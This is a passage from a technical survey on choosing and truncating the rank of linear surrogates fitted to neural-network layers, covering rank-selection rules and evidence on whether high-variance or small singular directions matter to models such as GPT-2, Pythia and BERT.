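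All three rules agree if the principal directions of the inputs are also the input singular directions of $W$, in the same order. With $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1,\,0.1)$ and the same inputs as before, the output variances are 3,600, 100 and 0.01, and every rule keeps direction 1. The rules also agree when $k$ is the full rank, because nothing is dropped.

### Changing the units

Suppose the first input of the original example is divided by 100, as in a change from centimetres to metres. Its coefficient in the full-rank map is then multiplied by 100, so $W$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,1,\,3)$ and every prediction stays the same. The singular values change from 3, 1 and 0.1 to 10, 3 and 1, so truncating the matrix at rank one now keeps direction 1 instead of direction 3. The first input's variance is now 0.04, so input truncation keeps direction 2, which happens to retain 88.5% of the output variance.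 Reduced-rank regression gives the same predictions as before because it ranks the fitted outputs, which have not changed.

The units of a network's activations are partly arbitrary in this way. In the MNIST network of Sugishita and colleagues, the first intermediate layer has no ReLU, so one could multiply its 20 activations by any invertible matrix $T$ and build $T^{-1}$ into the next layer's weights without changing the network's answer to any image. The matrix of the affine map fitted to the segment would change from $W$ to $WT^{-1}$. If $W$ is invertible, choosing $T=W$ makes this matrix the identity, whose singular values are all 1. The function the network computes therefore doesn't determine the spectrum of the fitted matrix.

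A dictionary adds more arbitrary scales. Multiplying one dictionary function by 10 divides its row of the matrix $A$ by 10, which changes the singular values but not the full-rank surrogate. The dictionary that Sugishita and colleagues shortened mixes raw activations, which can take any size, with radial basis functions, which lie between 0 and 1. The radial basis functions are also wide, falling to $1/e$ of their peak at a distance of about 32, so those with nearby centres are nearly identical. Nearly identical functions can lead to very large coefficients. If $\varphi_2=\varphi_1+0.01\,w$, producing the output $w$ takes coefficients of −100 and 100, and that direction has a singular value of about 141 however little $w$ varies.

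This doesn't invalidate their accuracy figures, which come from running the shortened surrogates. But for a given squared error on the recorded pairs, reduced-rank regression never needs more directions than truncating $A$, and may need fewer. Whipp uses reduced-rank regression instead of the SVD of the fitted matrix because, in transformers, the scale of a few outlier coordinates dominates that matrix's singular values.

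Reduced-rank regression still depends on the units of the outputs. Multiplying the first output by 10 raises its variance from 4 to 400, and the method then keeps direction 1. This freedom exists in the MNIST network too. Since $\max\{0,cz\}=c\max\{0,z\}$ for positive $c$, one can rescale each number leaving the segment and let the readout undo the change. The version of the theorem in Izenman's *Assessing Dimensionality in Multivariate Regression* (1979) makes the choice explicit with a weight matrix $\Gamma$:

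$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}A\le k}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-Ax)^{\top}\,\Gamma\,(y-Ax)\bigr]$$

for centred $x$ and $y$. The identity as $\Gamma$ gives ordinary reduced-rank regression. Using the inverse covariance of the outputs makes the minimum error the same in any units, at either end, and leads to canonical correlation analysis. This removes the arbitrariness at a price, because it ranks directions by how predictable they are and not by how much they vary. In the three-direction example every output is perfectly predictable, so all three directions tie. The data on the segment alone cannot settle which $\Gamma$ is right, since that depends on what the readout does with each output.

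### Singular vectors and DMD eigenvectors

DMD papers usually report eigenvectors, not singular vectors. Tu and colleagues define the DMD modes as the eigenvectors of the fitted operator, the directions that it returns unrotated, with $A\varphi=\lambda\varphi$. For a symmetric matrix these are also singular vectors. For other matrices they can be very different, and dropping the ones with small eigenvalues can go badly wrong. Consider

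$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&50\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-40\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two pieces belong to the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4. Their eigenvectors, $(1,0)$ and $(-100,1)$, lie along almost the same line, and the pieces largely cancel. Keeping only the piece with the larger eigenvalue leaves an error of 40 in the Frobenius norm, about four times the norm of $A$. The singular values are about 10.02 and 0.02, so the best rank-one approximation has an error of about 0.02.

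Eigenvectors also require that the two ends of the segment share a coordinate system. In a transformer they do, to some extent, because of the residual connections. In the MNIST network they don't. The third unit of the first intermediate layer has no special connection with the third unit of the fifth. Renumbering the units of the fifth layer, and the readout's weights with them, leaves the network's answers unchanged, but it can turn a fitted matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 1 into one with eigenvalues 1 and −1:

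$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1 and 1 in both cases.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate eigenvalues either. In the experiment of Kostic and colleagues, reduced-rank regression and the unrestricted fit both had a test error of 0.13, but the relative error for the second and third eigenvalues was 0.16 for reduced-rank regression and 0.48 for the unrestricted fit. Principal component regression had a higher test error and a relative eigenvalue error of 0.85.

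### Directions that the data do not determine

Singular vectors are not unique. Reversing the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the map unchanged, so a direction has no preferred sign. If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of the two input vectors can replace them, provided the output vectors change to match. All singular values of the identity matrix are equal, so every orthonormal basis is a set of singular vectors for it.

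Exact ties are rare in fitted matrices, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. Take the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1+\delta,\,1)$ and add a small number $\epsilon$ to both off-diagonal entries, as might happen if one refitted the map to a new sample of images. The leading singular vector turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\epsilon}{\delta}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$, the angle is about half a degree when the gap $\delta$ is 1 and 32 degrees when it is 0.01, although both singular values move by less than 0.01. The plane that the two vectors span can stay fixed while the vectors rotate within it. If the cutoff at rank $k$ separates two nearly equal singular values, even the retained subspace depends on the sample.

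A rank-$k$ map can also be written as a list of $k$ directions in more than one way. Such a map is a product $BD$ of two thin matrices, and for any invertible $k$ by $k$ matrix $R$ it is also the product of $BR$ and $R^{-1}D$, so the factors are not unique, as Izenman notes. The SVD picks one pair by requiring perpendicular directions in both the input and output spaces, but the data give no evidence that the network's own features, if it has any, are perpendicular. Whitening gives another list, and *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out that its input directions are no longer orthonormal after multiplication by $S^{-1}$.

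A shortened map determines the subspace of inputs it responds to and the subspace of outputs it can produce, so comparing those subspaces is safer than matching directions one by one. Kayal and Dashti do this for DMD modes, whose scale, complex phase and order are arbitrary. They take the span of the 50 strongest modes for each exam subject and measure the angles between two such subspaces. When they split a subject's questions in half, the subspace from one half identified the other half about 97% of the time. The subspaces are therefore reproducible, though individual modes within them may not be.

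## Choosing how many directions to keep

Every truncation method orders the directions, but someone still has to decide how many to keep. Common rules give very different ranks for, say, a matrix with 20 singular values, each 80% of the one before (1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on down to 0.014).

| Rule | Directions kept |
|---|---|
| 99% of the sum of the singular values | 18 |
| 99% of the sum of their squares | 11 |
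| 90% of the sum of the singular values | 10 |
| 90% of the sum of their squares | 6 |
| Values above 2.858 times the median | 5 |
| Values before the bend in the plot | No clear bend |

Two other criteria, error on held-out data and swap cost, require running the shortened map, so they can't be computed from the singular values alone.

### Shares and elbows

A share rule keeps the smallest number of directions $k$ for which

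$$\frac{\sigma_1^p+\dots+\sigma_k^p}{\sigma_1^p+\dots+\sigma_r^p}\ge\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen share such as 0.99 and $p$ is 1 or 2. *Parametric Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Reduced Order Modeling* (2022) adds up the singular values themselves. *Parsimonious Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) describes a rule based on cumulative energy, a term that usually refers to the squares. Squaring gives large values more weight, so the rule with squares never keeps more directions than the rule without them.

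Only the squared singular values directly measure error, because by the Eckart–Young theorem the discarded ones add up to the squared error of the truncated matrix. If that matrix holds the fitted outputs $WX$, keeping 99% of the sum of squares means that the truncated surrogate retains 99% of the variance that the full map explains. If the matrix is $W$ itself, the share describes the entries of $W$, and rescaling an input changes it.

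The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed the elbow rule in 1966. It involves plotting the singular values in decreasing order and looking for the point where they level off. Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, call the method popular but vague, and note that people often apply it by eye. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, warn that such plots can be quite unreliable. Even if the data vary equally in all directions, a finite sample produces a sloping plot. The elbow rule works best when a few singular values are much larger than the rest, which happens when the data consist of a simple signal plus noise.

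### A threshold designed for noise

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, gave a formula for choosing how many singular values to keep, which replaces judging by eye. It applies when we record an $n$ by $n$ matrix $Y=X+\sigma Z$, where $X$ has low rank and the entries of $Z$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and want to recover $X$ with the smallest squared error.

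It helps to measure singular values in units of $\sqrt n\,\sigma$. For large matrices, the noise alone then produces singular values up to about 2. A component of $X$ with singular value $x>1$ appears in $Y$ at about $x+1/x$, and the noise also rotates its singular vectors. Keeping the component therefore leaves a squared error of $2+3/x^2$, while dropping it leaves $x^2$. The two errors are equal at $x=\sqrt3$, and a component of that size appears in $Y$ at

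$$\sqrt3+\frac1{\sqrt3}=\frac4{\sqrt3}\approx2.309.$$

The best threshold is thus $2.309\,\sqrt n\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is unknown, one can use 2.858 times the median singular value, because most singular values of such a matrix come from noise. The constants are different for matrices that are not square.

This threshold can drop real components when keeping them would increase the error. Gavish and Donoho give the example of a 100 by 100 matrix whose signal has two components, of sizes 2.5 and 1.7. These should appear at about 2.90 and 2.29, both above the noise. But 2.29 is just below the threshold, because keeping that component would give an error of 3.04, while dropping it gives an error of 2.89. Donoho and colleagues extended the method to correlated noise, and in their example the smallest error also comes from keeping only three of the four true components. They suggest that a different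 technique may be preferable for counting significant factors.

Noise thresholds make sense for physical measurements. For example, *Data Driven Modeling of Nonlinear Dynamics in a Rotating Detonation Combustor* (Oexle, Breiten and Bohon, 2026) uses a criterion to separate noise from dynamics in high-speed video of detonation waves, where the camera's sensor adds noise to every frame.

### Why unmodelled nonlinearity is different

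A frozen network has no sensor noise, so the same image always produces the same activations. A surrogate's error on a recorded pair comes mostly from nonlinearity that the linear map cannot express, and that error is a fixed function of the input.

Mezić and colleagues divide the error of EDMD into an estimation error, which comes from having finitely many snapshots, and a projection error, which comes from having finitely many dictionary functions. Collecting more snapshots reduces only the estimation error.

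Unmodelled nonlinearity can also look like signal. Suppose that $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and a segment outputs $2x\,a+(x^2-1)\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The best linear map outputs $2x\,a$ and has rank one. Its residual, $(x^2-1)\,b$, has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $x$, but it lies entirely along $b$. With $M$ recorded pairs, the outputs have two large singular values, about $2\sqrt M$ and $1.4\sqrt M$. A noise threshold applied to the outputs would keep both and give rank two, although no linear function of $x$ can predict the part along $b$.

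Applying the threshold to the fitted outputs instead removes this problem, but the number of directions kept can then grow with the number of pairs, $M$. Bunea, She and Wegkamp derived such a rule for reduced-rank regression in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices* (2010). With $p$ inputs, $q$ outputs and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it keeps the singular values of $WX$ above a threshold slightly larger than $\sigma(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)$. These singular values grow with $\sqrt M$, while the threshold does not depend on $M$.

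For 20 inputs, 20 outputs and a residual with $\sigma=1$, the threshold is about 8.9. With 1,000 pairs, a direction passes if its fitted output has a standard deviation above 0.28. With the 58,052 pairs from the MNIST network, the cutoff falls to 0.037. The selected rank therefore rises with the amount of data until it reaches the full rank of the fitted map. This suits the aim of Bunea and colleagues, which was to recover the true rank of a matrix from noisy data. For a network segment, the rule identifies the directions that the sample is large enough to estimate, and there may be far more of these than the network needs.

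Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, used Gavish and Donoho's threshold to set the rank of DMD models when comparing neural networks. They note that denoising a matrix is a different objective from finding the rank that predicts best. In their tests with added noise on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, the threshold usually gave a rank near the bend in the prediction-error curve. The ranks from their simulated recurrent networks are harder to interpret because they reflect the noise level as well as the network. As the added noise increased, the threshold gave ranks of 156, 174, 68 and 29.

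### Held-out error and swap cost

Cross-validation can choose the rank without a noise level or a judgement about where a curve bends. Owen and Perry devised a special form of it for the SVD of a single matrix, because such a matrix has no separate outputs to predict. They hide some rows and columns, then predict the hidden entries from the rest. Cross-validation is easier with snapshot pairs, since one can fit a map of each rank on some inputs and measure its error on others. With text, the held-out part should be a continuous stretch because neighbouring passages resemble each other. Whipp used five such stretches for this reason.

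Cross-validation finds the rank at which extra directions start fitting noise in the sample. If there are many more pairs than coordinates, that may never happen, and the held-out error can keep falling until the map has full rank. Anyone who wants a low-rank map must then decide how much extra error to accept.

Another rule is to limit how much performance the network may lose when the surrogate is swapped in, for example to one point of accuracy, and to keep the smallest rank that stays within that limit. This is the only one of these rules that takes the readout into account, and the resulting rank applies to that readout, task and performance measure. The search for a rank needs data separate from the test set, because choosing the best of many settings on the test set makes the chosen one look better than it is. Sugishita and colleagues set aside 20% of their training images to choose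 settings for their compression comparison.

### When a low rank saves parameters

Storing the surrogate's $L$ by $D$ matrix $A$ whole takes $LD$ numbers. Storing its SVD at rank $s$ takes $sL$ numbers for the directions on the dictionary side, $sD$ for those on the output side and $s$ singular values. This is smaller only if

$$s(L+D+1)<LD.$$

With 21 functions and 20 outputs, the two sides are equal at $s=10$, so the SVD saves space only up to rank 9. With 120 functions it saves space up to rank 17. (One can do better by multiplying the singular values into one of the factors and rescaling so that part of a factor becomes the identity matrix. That leaves $s(L+D-s)$ numbers, which is below $LD$ for every rank less than full.)

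The dictionary also takes up space. Monomials need no stored parameters, but each radial basis function has a centre with as many coordinates as the activation. In the MNIST network, 100 such functions would need 2,000 numbers for their centres alone, more than the 1,680 parameters in the four layers that the surrogate replaces. Lowering the rank of $A$ therefore cannot make that surrogate smaller than the layers it replaces.

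### The rank sweep on the MNIST network

Sugishita and colleagues varied both the rank and the dictionary. Their dictionaries had 21 to 120 functions, consisting of the 20 coordinates and some radial basis functions. Accuracy rose gradually with dictionary size. For each dictionary, accuracy was roughly the same at all ranks above 10, so about half of the 20 possible directions were enough.

They found a similar number from the singular values, about 10 of which made up 99% of the "cumulative contribution". They do not say whether they summed the singular values or their squares. The accuracy result is more informative because it comes from running the shortened surrogates. It is also less surprising than it seems, because with ten digits, at most nine of the segment's output directions can affect the network's probabilities.

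The parameter counts used to compare sizes include the centres as well as the matrix entries. Surrogates with 0.2 to 0.4 times as many parameters as the original network reached about 80% accuracy, roughly 15 points below the original. The best settings at these sizes were either a very small dictionary at full rank or a somewhat larger one at a rank of about 10.

Sugishita and colleagues take this as a sign that restricted nonlinearity replaces the layers well. But the plain affine map had already reached 79.71% with 420 parameters, a quarter of the original number. A surrogate 0.4 times the original size can include at most six radial basis functions at full rank, or eight at rank 10. Surrogates in this range are therefore close to affine maps in both form and accuracy. The quadratic dictionary remains the stronger evidence for restricted nonlinearity.

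Below half the original size, the surrogates were more accurate than two kinds of pruning. Unstructured pruning sets individual small weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole rows or columns with small weights. This was an easy test, because the surrogates had been fitted to the segment's recorded outputs and the pruning used only the sizes of the weights.

The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning. When Sugishita and colleagues trained every compressed network for another five passes through the data, both kinds of pruned network improved considerably. The surrogates were then about as accurate as structured pruning below 0.4 times the original size, and less accurate than both pruning methods above it. Most of the best surrogates now had rank 20, which means no truncation. The researchers suggest that the truncated form may be unsuited to further training. They also kept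 the centres and widths of the radial basis functions fixed, so the surrogates had fewer parameters to adjust.

They repeated the comparison, without fine-tuning, on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images in the same format, using the same network design. The curves of accuracy against size were similar. This supports the compression result on a second dataset, but the curves do not show whether 10 directions are again enough.

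### Rank 1 and rank 376

Whipp defines the effective rank of a feed-forward block as the smallest rank at which reduced-rank regression reaches 90% of the full affine map's R². The table lists the effective rank of seven of the 36 blocks, along with the median R² across the 768 output coordinates.

| Block | R² | Median R² per coordinate | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
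| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

A single direction dominates the output of GPT-2's block 2, so a rank-one map reaches an R² of about 0.9. Whipp infers that such blocks would compress to almost rank one, but this is untested because the linear maps substituted into the language models had full rank. A rank-one map can move the output only along a single line, and later layers may depend on the small variations it leaves out. Whipp also cites a low perplexity increase of 0.77 for replacing block 2, but the detailed results list that figure for block 1.

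By contrast, Pythia's block 0 takes 376 directions to reach 90% of its full R². Storing an SVD of that rank takes 577,912 numbers, only 2% fewer than the 589,824 entries of the full matrix. The block is close to linear but not low-rank, so replacing it with a matrix saves parameters, but truncating that matrix to rank 376 saves almost nothing more.

The 90% cutoff strongly affects the effective rank when one direction has most of the variance. Suppose a perfectly linear block has one output direction with 95% of the variance and 100 others with 0.05% each. Its effective rank is 1 at a cutoff of 90%, 21 at 96% and 81 at 99%. Rescaling all 101 directions to equal variance would raise the effective rank at 90% from 1 to 91. Whipp mentions a reweighted measure of this kind as future work.

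An effective rank also doesn't measure how much of a block the linear map misses. In GPT-2's block 8, the full map has an R² of 0.22, so a reduced-rank map needs an R² of only about 0.2 to meet the criterion.

### What a reported rank has to specify

Bunea and colleagues use "effective rank" for a different quantity, the number of singular values of the true signal that exceed the noise level. The method of truncation also matters. Héas and Herzet found that with noisy data, truncating the full fit gave errors several orders of magnitude above the best possible at the same rank. In *Sharp Spectral Rates for Koopman Operator Learning*, Kostic, Novelli and colleagues (2023) proved error bounds for eigenvalues estimated from random systems whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time. If the true operator has rank $r$, reduced-rank regression at that rank has no systematic error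 with unlimited data, but principal component regression still can.

Anyone who reports a rank therefore also needs to report the matrix they truncated, how they weighted its directions, the criterion they used to stop adding directions, and the data they used.

| Reported rank | Matrix | Weighting | Criterion | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 of 20, MNIST segment | Dictionary coefficients $A$ | Every coefficient counts equally | Accuracy stops rising | Handwritten digits |
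| 1 of 768, GPT-2 block 2 | Fitted outputs | By output variance | 90% of full R² | Wikipedia text |
| 376 of 768, Pythia block 0 | Fitted outputs | By output variance | 90% of full R² | Wikipedia text |
| 29 to 174, recurrent networks | Recorded states with delays | Every entry counts equally | Noise threshold | Simulations with added noise |

The two ranks from Whipp's survey are comparable because they share all four specifications. The MNIST segment and the Pythia block may not be equally compressible, even though their ranks, 10 of 20 and 376 of 768, are both close to half. A 90% criterion could give a different rank for the MNIST segment, and the Pythia block might need more or fewer than 376 directions to keep the language model's perplexity low.

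## Whether the largest directions are the ones the network uses

All three truncation rules rank directions by their size in the recorded activations, the fitted matrix or the fitted outputs. The network may depend on directions other than the largest ones. To discuss this, we need to separate three properties of a direction.

A direction's variance is how much the activations differ along it from input to input. The readout's sensitivity to the direction is how much the network's scores change per unit step along it. For a unit vector $u$, this is the length of $Ju$, where $J$ is the readout's Jacobian. The direction's causal role in a behaviour is the effect on that behaviour of changing the original network's activations along the direction, within the range they take on real inputs.

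In the earlier three-direction example, the segment's outputs had variances 4, 100 and 9. Suppose the readout depends only on the third output and returns yes if that output is above average. The rank-one map that retains the most output variance, 88.5%, keeps only direction 2. The third output is then the same for every input, so the network gives the same answer every time. A map that keeps only direction 3 gets every answer right, although its R² is 0.08.

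Sensitivity alone can mislead too. If the readout computed $y_3+100\,y_4$, where $y_4$ is a fourth output that never varies, it would be most sensitive to $y_4$. Artificially changing $y_4$ would change the answers, but $y_4$ explains none of the differences between the network's answers to real inputs.

For a score $s=\sum_i g_iy_i$ with uncorrelated outputs, the two properties combine simply:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\sum_i g_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y_i).$$

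Each direction contributes its variance times its squared sensitivity, which gives 0, 0 and 9 in the example with three outputs. This formula is only a local approximation for real readouts, which are nonlinear.

### What a large share of the variance leaves out

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Samuel Salfati tested how much of GPT-2's performance remains when the state passed between layers keeps only its leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance. After block 3, two of the state's 768 directions account for 90% of its variance. Salfati projected the states in blocks 3 to 8 onto these components and measured perplexity.

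| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Keeping 256 directions leaves out only about 0.1% of the variance, but perplexity triples. As in the activations that Delisle and Tan studied, a few directions account for most of the variance, so the missing percentage is small even when perplexity is much worse. Perplexity improves steadily as the replacement keeps more high-variance directions, and 256 random directions might do far worse, so the table doesn't show that high-variance directions matter less than others.

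Salfati also added a little noise along each principal component and found the model about equally sensitive to all 768. The paper multiplies variance by sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, the product is exactly as concentrated as the variance, so eight directions should carry about 95% of the importance. The projection test contradicts this prediction. The noise test may have missed real differences in sensitivity because it averaged the change in log-probability over tokens, so gains on some tokens could cancel losses on others. It also used small perturbations, whereas the projection test removes hundreds of directions completely.

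For Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions of greatest variance at block 15 with the 128 that best predict the output of the last block, 31. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. If overlap means the average squared cosine between the subspaces, two random sets of that size would overlap by 3.1%, so variance barely helped identify the predictive directions. This is weaker evidence than the projection test, because the predictive directions came from canonical correlation analysis, which ignores variance by design. The analysis may also have used too few tokens for the number of coordinates, like the paper's linear fits for Mistral.

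### An easy feature and a hard one

The evidence is cleaner in a small network whose task is known exactly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs to compute the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others is odd, which is hard. The network learned to give both answers perfectly, and each answer has its own output, so neither matters more to the task.

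In the last hidden layer, the easy feature nevertheless accounts for far more of the variance. When the experimenters kept only the two leading principal components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, the hard feature was more robust than the easy one.

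They then changed the activations directly. For each feature, they computed the difference between the average activations with the feature present and with it absent, and added or subtracted multiples of that vector. A large enough change flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing any answer for the other feature. The hard feature needed a much smaller change, so the network is highly sensitive to it even though it accounts for little of the variance in the activations.

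The variance a feature takes up depends partly on the network's training history. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two features, although the easy one still dominated. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into later components. The bias toward easy features isn't universal. In one experiment with ResNet image classifiers, shape took up more variance than colour even though it was harder to learn.

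If this network's inputs are independent and equally often 0 and 1, whether four of them have an odd sum is uncorrelated with each input. The best affine surrogate from the inputs to the last hidden layer would therefore miss the hard feature at every rank.

### One mode or fifty

Kayal and Dashti looked for information about a text's topic rather than an effect on the answer. They compared exam subjects by the span of each subject's strongest DMD modes, ranked by total contribution to the recorded states, and varied the number of modes. One score is the share of subjects for which at least one of the three nearest subjects by modes is also among the three nearest by the meaning of the subject's name. The other is the share whose nearest neighbour by modes belongs to the same broad category, such as the humanities.

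| Modes | Shares a neighbour in meaning | Nearest subject in same category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Chance | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The dominant mode alone is close to chance at matching subjects by meaning, though it carries some information about the category. Most of the improvement comes by ten modes, and the scores level off at about 50. A rank-one summary would therefore miss most of the topic information in these subspaces.

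Part of the gain from using 50 modes may come simply from having 50 angles between two subjects instead of one. Repeating the comparison with 50 random directions from the same states, or with the 50 leading principal components, would show how much the choice of modes matters. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the modes with principal components or intervene on the modes. Their scores show that the modes differ by topic, but not whether the model relies on them.

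### Removing small components can improve accuracy

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) give evidence for keeping only the largest directions in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), replaces one weight matrix of a trained language model with its best low-rank approximation, computed by truncating the matrix's SVD rather than by fitting a surrogate. They searched for the best matrix, layer and rank on a fifth of each dataset and tested the result on the rest.

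GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, answered 13.3% of a set of factual questions correctly. Reducing the rank of a single matrix raised this to 24.1%, with no further training. The improvement was largest for facts that appear rarely in the training text. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% in inferring gender from short biographies, but fell from 19.6% to 19.5% on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions.

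The gains came mostly from reducing the rank of feed-forward matrices in later layers. Attention matrices could also lose much of their rank with little harm, but reducing the rank of early feed-forward matrices made the model worse. Perplexity on the training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0 or 4.9, depending on which feed-forward matrix was reduced, so the small components had contributed modestly to predicting ordinary text.

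To find out what that contribution was, Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components. On the questions whose answers LASER had corrected, the model now gave either a wrong answer of the right kind or a common word such as "the". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) reports the same effect in Pythia-1B. After the words "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Rank reduction lowered the probability of "the" to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" to 0.300.

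The model was thus using the removed components, which supported a different continuation. The full model's "the" isn't a mistake, because the model goes on to write "the north of Spain". Chen and colleagues note that a more specific prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", produces "Spain" without any rank reduction. If removing a component changes a model's answers, the model was relying on it, and the reduced model is a less faithful copy even if more of its answers are correct.

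Whether rank reduction helps also depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

### Small singular values before and after fine-tuning

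In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix in a Pythia model into ten equal groups by size. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, such as every query matrix, and measured perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most in every type of matrix. In the two types of feed-forward matrix, however, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. Below the largest singular values, size is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on them.

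One proposed explanation depends on the shape of the matrix. A random square matrix has many singular values near zero, but in a random matrix that is much longer than it is wide, all of them are well above zero. If a trained matrix of that shape has a very small singular value, the network may have learned it, because shrinking one direction changes its weight relative to the others. Consistent with this, the input directions of the smallest singular values in several feed-forward matrices lined up with principal directions of the activations much more than those from the middle of the range did.

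To address the conflict with LASER, Staats and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values either before or after fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing them before fine-tuning left accuracy unchanged within the margin of error, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, and that LASER helped because Sharma and colleagues had not fine-tuned their models first.

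The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because fine-tuning can repair the damage when the components are removed first. The unchanged accuracy shows that BERT could learn the task without those components, but it may have been using them before they were removed. In Pythia, small singular values also mattered without any task-specific fine-tuning. A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that the studies measured different things. Sharma and colleagues searched for the one matrix whose truncation most improved a chosen task, while Staats and colleagues truncated all matrices of a type and measured general text prediction. Perplexity rose in both studies.

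### Whether single directions are readable

A direction is readable if a person can describe which inputs produce large values along it and the description holds for new inputs. There is reason to doubt that singular directions are readable, because an SVD forces them to be perpendicular, and directions with nearly equal singular values can be rotated among themselves with little change to the operator. The evidence on readability comes mainly from the weight matrices of trained networks, so it applies to fitted surrogates only by analogy.

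Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. In an attention head that earlier research had linked to this task, the seventh singular direction separates names from actions. It averaged 3.52 on names and −4.44 on words such as "went" and "gave". The twenty-eighth responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The largest direction is also interpretable, but it is the least informative of the three about who should receive the drink. It mostly marks the first token of the text, where its value is 20 to 25 times larger than elsewhere.

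Davis Brown describes a similar pattern in an exploratory study of convolutional image classifiers. The top singular direction was systematically harder to interpret than the others. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes share. Some other directions were easier to interpret than single neurons.

We can't judge from hand-picked examples how common readable directions are. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses an automatic test, which treats the two signs of each attention matrix's top three singular directions as separate features. A language model writes an explanation of each feature from the 16 text examples with the highest values. The test then scores the explanation on 28 examples, 20 of which don't activate the feature. Looking only at the top three directions would have missed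 both of the name directions in GPT-2.

A direction may also combine several concepts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It argues that labelling a singular vector with its nearest words interprets it incompletely, and instead describes each vector as a combination of a few concepts.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer a theory of when the directions should be meaningful. An attention head scores a pair of tokens $r$ and $s$ with a matrix $\Omega$, and the SVD splits the score into separate terms:

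$$r^{\top}\Omega s=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(r^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}s).$$

A term is large only if $r$ has a large component along $u_k$ and $s$ has one along $v_k$. Franco and colleagues prove that if a head should respond only when one particular feature is present in $r$ and another in $s$, training leads to a matrix of rank one. If the full set of features is spread evenly in all directions, the matrix's singular vectors are exactly those two features. In a small simulated model with several such pairs, training also made the relevant features nearly perpendicular, so each could match its own singular vector.

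In tests of real models on the same name-completion task, one to four terms were typically enough in Pythia-160M to reach the head's preference for the token it attended to, and the largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. A term's size depends on the tokens as well as on $\sigma_k$, so ranking directions by $\sigma_k$ alone can discard directions that determine where the head attends.

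The count of one to four probably understates how many directions are involved, because it is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 1 and a single term reaches it, although all four affect the result. Franco and colleagues also did not examine the features of real models directly. Their theory concerns attention matrices, whose singular vectors training can shape, whereas a matrix fitted afterwards to a nonlinear segment was not itself trained.

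### Intervening on a direction

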